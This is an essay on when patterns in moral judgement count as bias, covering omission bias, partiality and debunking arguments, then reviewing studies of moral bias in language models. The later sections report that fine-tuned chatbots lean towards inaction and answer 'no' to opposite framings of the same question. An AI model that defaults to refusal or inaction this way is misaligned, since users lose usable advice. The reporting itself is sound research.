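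Even then, an order effect may not be a sign of bias, because an earlier case may draw attention to something that matters in the next one. In another of Troop and Lagnado's studies, participants judged shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their apprentice. They rated the reasonableness of the sailors' legal defence at 52 out of 100 when this case came first, but at 36 when they had just read about a crew that drew lots. Perhaps the other case made them realise that a fairer procedure was available. If so, the order effect was partly learning. One of the verdicts would still be mistaken, because order doesn't change what the sailors did, but the shift would not be a sign of bias. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let’s not get ahead of ourselves*, mention similar evidence that some trolley order effects come from people updating their beliefs on new information. But Troop and Lagnado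 could not produce their effects by drawing attention to the relevant considerations in other ways, so learning may not be the whole explanation.

A pair of cases may also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the safe programme really is better in the first description than in the second, and switching between programmes is rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether a problem came first or second, but the effect was weaker when the problem came second. They also expected a smaller effect among experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact, but did not find one. These are good reasons to doubt that Mandel's explanation applies to their study, though some other difference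 in meaning might still contribute.

The premise is harder to defend when the feature concerns the people in the story. In one experiment that Demaree-Cotton discusses, philosophers and non-philosophers considered whether someone is obliged to shoot one person to save several others. Among the philosophers, 36 percent said yes when the story was about "you", but only 9 percent did when it was about "Jim". Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 19 percent saying yes for "you" and 53 percent for "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong treats the agent's identity as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's, and those things may matter morally.

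In Haidt and Baron's experiment, what counts as a mistake depends on the premise. If d is the order of the stories, almost everyone would agree that the shift from 88 to 66 percent reveals mistakes. The same answers can also be tested with d as the buyer's relationship to Nick. Most participants judged the lie worse when the buyer was a friend. Someone who thinks friendship makes no difference to the wrongness of a lie will call those participants inconsistent, but most people will not, because they think betraying a friend is worse than deceiving a stranger.

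The same goes for sex, nationality and kinship. If the liver system ranks a man above a woman whose file is otherwise identical, and sex doesn't affect the prognosis, nearly everyone will call the difference a bias. Nationality is more controversial, since some people think a country's health service may put its own citizens first. Many people also think that parents ought to save their own child before a stranger's. If changing a stranger into a relative changes the decision in 30 of 100 pairs, there are at least 30 errors, provided that kinship is irrelevant. Someone who doesn't grant that need not accept that there are any.

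In his analysis of the disease problem, Knobe finds he has three intuitions that cannot all be true: the safe programme is right under one description, the risky programme is right under the other, and the right answer can't differ between them. An invariance test shows that one of the three must be given up, but not which one. In the disease problem, hardly anyone would give up the claim that the answers must match, but that claim may be the most doubtful of the three in cases involving friendship or kinship. Still, people's views about relevance may be steadier than their verdicts, since Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* cites a study in which framing did not affect those views.

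### Tests without moral truth

Error theorists, who deny that there are moral facts, can't use flips to estimate how far a judge is from the moral truth, but they can still object to inconsistency. Demaree-Cotton reports Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that people who deny that moral judgements are true or false can still call an unstable way of forming them unacceptable. And if a hospital simply adopts the rule that patients with the same medical needs get the same priority, an error theorist can use an invariance test to check whether a program follows it.

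A relativist who judges verdicts by a society's moral code can accept the whole test, as long as the code treats d as irrelevant. Presumably every code treats typeface as irrelevant. But a code that gives men a stronger claim to medical care treats sex as relevant, and by that code a system that puts men first makes no mistake. The test is less useful to a relativist who thinks moral truth depends on each person's attitudes at the moment of judging, because two opposite verdicts from the same person could then each be true when given. This relativist would need a more stable standard, such as the values the person would hold after reflection, to call one of the verdicts a mistake.

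The premise that a feature is irrelevant can also come from the judge. Rehren and Blunden discuss the philosophers Campbell and Kumar's theory of "consistency reasoning", in which people revise their moral views when they notice that they have judged two cases differently although the cases are alike "by one's own lights". A doctor who believes that a patient's accent should make no difference, but finds that she tends to favour one accent, could drop the habit or decide that accents matter after all. Consistency alone does not determine which she should do. A program may have no view of its own about which features matter, in which case the premise has to come from its makers, its users or the people it affects.

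### Consistent and wrong

Invariance tests can detect favouritism but not a moral error that affects every case alike. The football coach in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treated all his players like dogs. A researcher could change a player's name, race or position without changing how the coach treated him, so the coach would pass every such test despite wronging every player. The chatbot that recommends deceiving rich and poor patients alike would also pass.

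An engineer who tries only to eliminate flips can make a system worse. Suppose the liver system assesses 100 pairs of patients, and the patients in each pair are identical except that one is a company director and the other is a cleaner. In 30 pairs, it accepts the director for the waiting list but refuses the cleaner, and it accepts everyone else. If the right decision is always to accept, the system has made 30 mistakes. The engineer could remove all the flips and get a perfect score on the invariance test either by accepting the 30 cleaners, which would leave no mistakes, or by refusing the 30 directors, which would raise the number to 60.

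## When is a pattern in moral judgement a bias, and when is it a principle?

Almost everyone agrees that typeface and the order of cases should not affect a moral judgement. But psychologists also use the word "bias" for patterns that are correct according to some moral theories. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Researchers have looked for it in language models as well as in people. Another is the tendency to favour family and friends. Someone who wants to remove either pattern has to take a side in moral philosophy.

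### The experiments on omission bias

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely but would itself kill some children, not necessarily the same ones. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate that the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 would save lives overall, yet only 9 percent would accept 9 or more deaths per 10,000, and 23 percent would accept no deaths. When told that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47 percent accepted 9 deaths per 10,000.

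In another experiment, students imagined they were parents deciding whether to vaccinate their child against a disease that killed 10 in 10,000. On average, they would accept a vaccine whose side effects killed up to about 5.5 in 10,000. If the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the disease, they would accept up to about 7.1 deaths in 10,000. A given risk of death is equally bad for the child in both cases, so the students seem to have cared whether they would be the cause.

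In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge others' behaviour. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play Ivan, a famous professional, in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Ivan orders it, and Ivan gets a stomach ache. Of 57 students, 65 percent rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects the guilty driver by either lying to the police or saying nothing, and 68 percent rated saying nothing as less bad.

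Perhaps the students assumed that John wanted to harm Ivan more when he spoke. The researchers therefore wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Of the 33 students who said that John's intention was the same either way, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse.

The researchers also asked 48 students to rate medical decisions. Doing nothing carried a 20 percent chance of brain damage, and treatment carried a 15 percent chance. Students rated doing nothing as the better choice in 13 percent of the comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two risks, students preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2 percent of the comparisons.

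Later studies have mostly supported the finding about moral ratings. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 people, each of whom read one ending per story. Participants rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful inactions, by almost half a standard deviation. But they also thought the harm was more intentional when it came from an action, and most moral theories let intentions affect blame, so part of the difference may be legitimate. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame.

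The vaccination studies are more controversial. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether they show a general bias, and critics would rather ask people whether they would vaccinate than have them balance numerical risks. *The omission strategy* proposes that people also have a selfish reason to choose omissions over actions, because others condemn omissions less.

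These results show that people treat actions and omissions differently, but not that they are wrong to do so. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that they call the pattern a bias because they assume the distinction is morally irrelevant when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. They cite the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who argued that actions and omissions differ mainly in how many ways there are to bring about the result. John has only a few ways to get Ivan to eat the dressing but countless ways of not warning him, and it is hard to see why that should matter morally. They also define a bias as a way of thinking that prevents people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. By this definition, someone can have the bias and still endorse the distinction after careful thought.

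### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

Philosophers usually discuss this as the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes James Rachels's 1975 argument against it. In Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

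This is a kind of invariance test, but one meant to show that a feature is morally irrelevant rather than assume it. Shelly Kagan objects that a feature may matter in some cases and not in others, so one pair of matching verdicts can't show that it never matters.

Warren Quinn defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm in 1989 by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. He argued that if others may kill a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his body belongs to the community, not to him. He has real authority over it only if his refusal can sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs. Frances Howard-Snyder replies that this doesn't explain why the right against being harmed, in particular, should take priority over a right to be helped. Fiona Woollard tries to explain this by arguing that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only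 if others may not harm them and morality does not always require people to use them for others' benefit.

Suppose a hospital could save two dying patients by killing a healthy visitor and dividing the visitor's liver between them. Killing the visitor would result in fewer deaths, but Quinn's theory forbids it. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, would normally forbid it too, since people would stop visiting a hospital that did this. But if the doctors could keep it secret and there were no other bad effects, a simple consequentialist theory would favour it.

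However, Quinn's theory doesn't support everyone who showed omission bias in the experiments. Quinn thinks killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified letting die, because blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on whether someone acted or failed to act. John has the same motive and expects the same stomach ache whether he speaks or keeps quiet. Quinn could therefore agree with the psychologists that speaking and keeping quiet are equally bad.

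The distinction also gives parents little reason to refuse a vaccine that would halve their own child's risk of death, since vaccinating doesn't sacrifice the child for anyone else. It gives patients similarly little reason to reject a safer treatment for themselves. A compulsory programme is harder to judge because it lowers every child's risk in advance but will kill some children who would otherwise have lived. One student objected that the government can't force parents to give a child a vaccine that could kill the child. This objection resembles Quinn's concern with authority over one's own body.

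Ritov and Baron argue that if someone must either kill five people or let ten die, all drawn at random from the same population, killing the five is right. Every member of the population would prefer it, because it halves their risk. They say that opponents who rely on intuitions about particular cases beg the question, because the reliability of those intuitions is in dispute. But they also assume that what people would prefer in advance determines what others may do to them, and someone who believes in strong individual rights can deny that.

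More data of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, a runaway train threatens either two or three workers, depending on which track it takes. Of 32 students, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three than to leave it heading for them. A consequentialist who holds everything else equal would say that all 21 were mistaken, while someone who thinks that doing harm needs more justification than allowing it can say that they were all right.

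### May people favour their own?

The dispute about partiality has a similar structure. Antony imagines a lifeboat with room for one more person while a stranger and someone you love are struggling in the water. Many people think you may save the one you love. Kant's moral theory seems to require a random choice, while utilitarianism allows you to save the one you love only if that does more good overall.

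Antony thinks these theories neglect how much people need partiality. Children need years of attention from particular adults. Providing it can be exhausting, infuriating and boring, and she thinks most parents would fail if a sense of duty were their only motive. They also need to love their children, and that love is partial.

Kelly allows that morality can require people to be biased, and parental love may also be such a case. A review of his book in Public Discourse gives the example of a mother at a swimming pool who can save either her own drowning daughter or a stranger's son. She saves the boy because he has better prospects. Most people would find this callous, but they would judge a lifeguard less harshly for the same choice, because a lifeguard has a duty to protect everyone at the pool.

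On Kelly's account, we can describe a mother who saves her daughter either as rightly departing from a norm of impartiality or as following a norm of parental care, in which case she isn't biased in the pejorative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality calls "bias" a loaded term because it implies that people are right to exclude the consideration in question. Anyone who criticises the mother as biased therefore assumes that her relationship to the girl should not have counted.

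Impartialists can accept that parents should usually favour their own children. If children do best when particular adults put them first, a practice that allows this may benefit everyone's children. On this view, kinship has no moral weight of its own, and the practice loses its justification wherever it does more harm than good. But this account seems to miss the mother's reason for saving her daughter, which has little to do with the general benefits of family life. In *Partiality*, Keller (2013) discusses theories that look for the reason elsewhere, such as in a loved one's place in a person's own projects.

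Antony nevertheless concedes a great deal to the impartialists, because she thinks partiality is justified only in a just society. Without good public schools or adequate health care, she says, the partiality she shows her own family is morally unjustifiable. She would change society so that all parents can give their children these benefits, rather than tell rich parents to stop favouring theirs. That leaves unclear what rich parents should do in the meantime, and an impartialist may reasonably say they should give much more to other people's children.

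### Debunking arguments

Some philosophers and psychologists try to settle these disputes with debunking arguments, which aim to show that a moral judgement deserves less trust because of what caused it. The Andersons' appeal to evolved favouritism is one example, but the best-known ones concern the trolley problem.

Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but think it wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. They proposed that fast emotional processes produce the judgement that pushing is wrong, while slower, more flexible reasoning produces judgements in favour of saving the greater number. In a later experiment, a distracting task interfered with judgements in favour of saving the greater number, but not with judgements that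 such harm is wrong.

In a 2005 article, "Ethics and Intuitions", the philosopher Peter Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could kill only at close quarters, such as by hitting or strangling, so humans evolved strong emotional reactions against such violence. They had no chance to evolve a similar reaction against killing someone by diverting a trolley. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available to our distant ancestors. He and Greene conclude that we should discount the intuitions typical of deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome, but not those typical of consequentialism.

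*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker 2009) replies that neuroscientific arguments against deontological intuitions face a dilemma. Some infer that an intuition is unreliable directly from its emotional or evolved origin. This is a bad inference because emotions can be accurate, and the tendency to care about saving lives presumably evolved too, so an evolved origin can't discredit deontological intuitions alone. Better arguments add that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as physical closeness, but that premise is itself a moral judgement. Berker says that once someone accepts it, the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, since we can tell without a brain scan that pushing a man involves being close to him.

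Greene (2010) replied in a work in progress, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*. He agrees that science alone can't establish a moral conclusion, but argues that it can help establish one. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. Together with the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, this implies that some of their decisions are unfair. The premise is moral, but the argument also needs the finding.

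Greene applies the same reasoning to the footbridge case. In a 2009 study, he and his colleagues found that people's judgements depend partly on "personal force", roughly whether the killer pushes the victim or does something less direct, such as throwing a switch. Doubts that a human body could stop a trolley explain little of the objection to pushing, since taking account of such expectations reduced the difference between the footbridge and switch cases by only about 10 percent. Greene thinks that personal force shouldn't make a moral difference.

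This is a good answer to the claim that the science adds nothing to the argument, since people may not know which features influence them until someone runs an experiment. Greene accepts that the neuroscience contributes only indirectly, by supporting his psychological theory. But Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise about which features are relevant, and this premise doesn't establish as much as Greene wants. A deontologist can agree that personal force is irrelevant and still say that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means of stopping the trolley. The experiment would then cast doubt on people's reactions without refuting the principle.

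*Conclusion*, a lecture that discusses a later version of Greene's argument, suggests that we may have to stop relying on unreasoned judgements about particular cases and disputed principles if we want knowledge in ethics. It adds that this would not prove consequentialism, since consequentialists who support their theory with a disputed principle, such as that only outcomes matter, would face the same restriction.

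Critics have also tried to debunk the distinction between doing and allowing harm. People usually mind losing something more than failing to gain it, which may explain their answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Killing may seem worse than letting die only because people see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain. Frances Kamm responds with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for protection against a coming plague of poisonous snakes, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Running that person over still seems wrong.

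According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral views affect whether they describe behaviour as doing or allowing. This finding may be more troubling for the distinction, although Cushman and colleagues don't regard it as a special problem. If people call something "doing" because they already condemn it, they can't then use that description to justify condemning it.

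Debunking partiality is just as difficult. Antony accepts that love is largely an instinct and that our species probably depends on it to survive, but she denies that this makes it an illusion or disguised self-interest. Evolution presumably also explains why people dislike pain, but impartialists don't conclude from this that pain is unimportant.

### Does emotion distort moral judgement?

Greene's and Singer's conclusion is more plausible if emotion mainly interferes with moral thinking. But many philosophers, going back at least to Aristotle, have regarded appropriate feelings as part of good judgement. Someone who feels compassion may notice suffering that a colder observer would overlook.

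Some of the evidence for Greene's theory fits either view. Researchers have found that certain patients with brain damage that blunts their emotions are unusually willing to approve of pushing the stranger. The damage has removed a bias if emotion distorts judgement here, but it has removed an ability if emotion helps people appreciate what is wrong with using someone in this way. Choosing between these interpretations requires deciding whether pushing the stranger is wrong.

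There is also little evidence that unrelated emotions have much effect on moral judgement. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combined the results of 50 studies in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the moral question, for example with a bad smell. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared after a correction for publication bias.

A doctor's distress at a patient's suffering is different because it responds to something that matters, but it can still mislead. People often feel more sympathy for someone in front of them than for people they will never meet, so a doctor might favour a patient who weeps in the consulting room over a sicker one known only from a file. The remedy is to give the absent patient's suffering its proper weight, and a doctor who felt nothing for either patient might have no motive to do so.

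### What a designer takes on

Some patterns in human moral judgement are mistakes according to nearly every moral theory. Two descriptions of the same programme should not lead to opposite verdicts, and a jury should not sentence a defendant to death because of his race. Even defenders of partiality can condemn a doctor who moves a cousin up the waiting list, because a doctor has a duty to treat everyone fairly. A designer who removes these patterns from a system still relies on moral premises, but people with very different theories can accept them.

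Moral theories disagree about whether killing needs more justification than letting die, how far people may favour their families in private life, and whether it is wrong to use one person to save several. A designer who "corrects" one of these patterns commits the system to one side of the disagreement. Suppose a medical system treats harmful actions and harmful omissions as equivalent whenever the intentions and outcomes are the same. It will recommend vaccines that lower a patient's risk, as most people would want. But its principles would not rule out killing a visitor to save two patients. Outside the hospital, the same view implies that bombing civilians is acceptable if it reduces total deaths.

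Leaving the distinction in place is also a moral choice. A system that refuses to cause any death may let many more people die, and Ritov and Baron insist that any principle that leads to more deaths needs a strong justification. A designer could limit the correction to cases where the patient who bears an action's risks is also the one whose overall risk it lowers. Quinn and a consequentialist could then agree on much of the system's behaviour, though they would still disagree about sacrificing one patient for another.

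A reason that justifies a pattern in human moral judgement may not apply to a machine. Kamm notes that if killing is wrong because of the victim's moral status, it is equally wrong when a machine does it. But if the reason depends on the agent's personal point of view, it may not apply to a machine that has no subjective experience. Similarly, Antony's defence of parental love does not justify favouritism in a hospital's ranking system, because the system is not a parent.

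Even designers who think the distinction between doing and allowing is irrelevant might keep it. Spranca and colleagues acknowledge that people may make better moral judgements overall by following the distinction consistently than by trying to reason as an ideal theory requires, although they doubt this. Similarly, a machine that often miscalculates the consequences of killing might make better judgements by following a rule against it. Its designers would then have a consequentialist reason to include the rule, and they could do so without regarding it as a bias.

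## What have tests of language models measured as moral bias?

Researchers have measured moral bias in language models against three kinds of standard. Some researchers change a supposedly irrelevant feature of a question, such as the label on an option, and check whether the model's verdict stays the same. Others compare a model's verdicts with those of a group of people, or with answers that annotators have marked as correct. A model can do well by one standard and badly by another, and a newer version may behave differently, so a finding means little unless the reader knows which model version and standard were used.

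### Labels, pronouns and gender

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an experiment in which language models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. In one case, the car could drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy on board. Takemoto, who ran the original experiment, had reported that models had preferences about age, sex, social status and other features.

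Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment on 50,000 cases with LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

A model's habit of choosing one label can look like a moral preference. Suppose a model always picks (B), and the younger group survives under (B) in 60 percent of the cases. The model will save the younger group 60 percent of the time, even though age has no effect on its choice. Oh and Demberg found that the original cases were unbalanced in this way. When they balanced them, some models turned out to be choosing at random on several features. A label shouldn't decide whom the car spares, and we can recognize that without knowing whom it should spare.

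Gender is also irrelevant to most claims about what people deserve. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". Human annotators had marked half as reasonable and half as unreasonable. Fernandes and colleagues wrote 26 variants of each sentence, changing only whom it was about, and had nine models classify all 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair. The models included Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, GPT-4o mini and several open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

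The models tended to favour non-binary subjects and disfavour men. Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but it was 19.6 percent more likely to call a sentence fair when it was about a non-binary person in the third person singular, and 22.9 percent more likely to call a sentence unfair when it addressed a group of men as "you". Its accuracy was similar for both groups, at 73.7 percent for sentences about non-binary people and 74.6 percent for those about men. A model can be equally accurate for two groups even if it wrongly calls sentences about one group fair and sentences about the other unfair.

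Fernandes and colleagues marked gender by inserting phrases such as "as a man", which weakens the irrelevance premise. A sentence saying that you, as a man, deserve a raise could suggest that being a man is part of the reason, and a model would be right to reject that. But this doesn't obviously explain why the models were also harsher on sentences addressed to "you" in general.

Xu, Zhu and Yan found comparable effects in ethical dilemmas that mentioned protected attributes. Over 50,400 trials, these attributes influenced the choices of all nine models they tested, and the open-source models had stronger preferences for marginalised groups.

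### "No" to both questions

If your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, you could ask whether you should leave the call to help, or whether you should stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both questions gives you no usable advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models often answer this way and that people rarely do.

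*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) considered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems. The dilemmas were about issues such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The collective action problems set self-interest against the good of a group, for example when deciding whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They were also more likely to answer "no". In the collective action problems, they were more altruistic than people.

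The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models' answers still depended on the wording, while people's remained fairly stable. The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers who was in the wrong in a quarrel. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

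404 Media also reports a result that casts doubt on the models' altruism. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They would therefore appear almost perfectly altruistic in a test where the altruistic option never required action, but only about as altruistic as ordinary people if it always did.

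The yes/no result counts as a bias as long as equivalent questions deserve matching answers, which hardly anyone would deny. Calling the preference for inaction a bias requires the more controversial premise that acting and failing to act are morally equivalent. Cheung and colleagues also compared each model with the average across people, and opposite biases cancel out in an average. If half the participants lean towards "yes" by 20 points and the other half lean towards "no" by the same amount, the average gap is zero, although every participant is biased. So the comparison shows that each model was more biased than people were on average, but not that it was more biased than a typical person.

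In the fourth study, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. The version that developers had fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well had caused the biases. This is plausible, because developers often fine-tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who sees one answer at a time can't tell that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and developers' methods differ.

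### Separating a word from a verdict

A recent test of omission bias does not distinguish a model's preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that consistently favours ending the deer's suffering should say "yes" to telling the friend to go ahead and "no" to stopping the friend. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

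They tested 13 models, including these six:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.3 had less omission bias than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was less consistent overall, because it more often chose to intervene in both versions. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce omission bias by changing the models' instructions. Telling eight of the models to think step by step lowered the average rate of "no" to both from 30 to 14 percent, but raised the rate of "yes" to both from 6 to 14 percent. Telling the models to imagine the reversed situation raised the rate of "no" to both to 57 percent.

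These percentages probably overstate how often the problem arises. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of five simulated philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, disagreed. In a random sample from the larger pool of scenarios, models answered "no" to both versions 17 percent of the time on average, rather than 30. Some of these inconsistent answers may not be mistakes. Someone who thinks that killing the deer and leaving it alone are equally defensible could reasonably let events take their course in both versions. A bigger problem is that the passive answer is always "no", so a model that tends to say "no" gets the same score as one that favours inaction.

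Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates such effects. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with more or less reasoning before the answer, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses a course of action when doing so requires a "yes" ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when it requires a "no" ("Do you oppose?"). The bias is

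b = p₊ − p₋

A model with a settled view would score zero. With extended reasoning off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, meaning it was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the same course when that required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Huang also tested the model with "no" printed first, and the score shrank to −0.49. Comparing the two results, Huang attributed −0.70 of the original score to the word and −0.21 to the printed order, which worked against the word effect when "no" came first. Some of the double "no" answers that Lee and colleagues got from the same model may therefore reflect a bias toward the word "no".

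Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, to see whether a model tends to affirm whatever a question proposes. In the ordinary test, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off appeared almost unbiased, at −0.08, and would have ranked among the best models. But with neutral labels and everything else balanced, it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. The word "yes" always accompanies that verdict in a yes/no question, so a bias towards the verdict and a bias against the word can cancel out.

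Every configuration had at least one such effect. Reasoning did not reliably remove these effects, although Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its maximum setting. An earlier paper, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found a related pattern on a wider range of questions. Switching from neutral labels to yes/no answers in English increased the number of responses equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

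Oh and Demberg took the instability of LLaMA2-7B-chat as evidence that it lacked moral reasoning abilities in these scenarios. Huang's results suggest a different interpretation for newer models. When these models rated each course of action on a scale, their ratings were fairly stable across 24 formats and largely agreed with the decisions they gave in free text. They seem to have fairly settled positions on the dilemmas, which a yes/no question can hide. Those positions may still be wrong, but researchers must measure them properly before judging whether they are.

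### Inconsistency that is only noise

A model may give different verdicts when given exactly the same text twice, so some changes of verdict are not a response to wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this variation first. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault in 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" When they repeated the question, 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

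Trivial edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range and so may be noise. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent, but these versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the change of viewpoint may not explain the whole effect.

Other edits pushed verdicts in a particular direction. The models blamed the narrator more often when an edit had the narrator admit to reacting this way before, or say that most people thought they had overreacted. van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat these additions as persuasion, but a history of similar behaviour is surely relevant to whether someone is at fault, and other people's opinions may be evidence too, so a model that took them into account might be judging well.

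The task format had the largest effect. In a smaller sample, the researchers varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and whether it chose from set answers or replied freely. Only 35.7 percent of verdicts were the same in all three formats. Some of this disagreement may come from sorting free replies into categories, since two human annotators chose the same category only 66 percent of the time.

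### Distance from human judgement

Researchers can compare a model with people instead of testing it against itself. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis had 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scene, a girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

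Compared with the average ratings in an earlier American survey, the models were harsher on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones. Kirgis warns that these results are preliminary because they rest on few questions and a single human sample.

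A model can differ from the average person without being wrong. The difference between their ratings is the difference between their biases, and like the gap between two scores in an invariance test, it doesn't show how large either bias is. Suppose people rate the employee's disloyalty at 2 on average and a model rates it at 1. The model is closer if the right rating is 0.8, but people are closer if it is 2.2. Kirgis writes that most models "overvalue" liberal foundations relative to the human baseline. Without that qualification, "overvalue" would imply that Americans in the survey had given loyalty its proper weight.

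The same comparison can still be useful for other aims. A company that wants its chatbot to reflect its users' values, for instance, has reason to care how far the chatbot's values differ from theirs. But the company has then chosen representativeness as its standard, and a perfectly representative model would reproduce all its users' prejudices.

The human standard also depends on who supplies it. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12 dilemmas with those that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals gave in earlier studies. Neither model would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, but 37 percent of the people who read the case in Persian would, as would 35 percent of those who read it in English and 50 percent of those who read it in Arabic. The gap between the models and people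 therefore ranges from 35 to 50 percentage points, depending on the group used for comparison.

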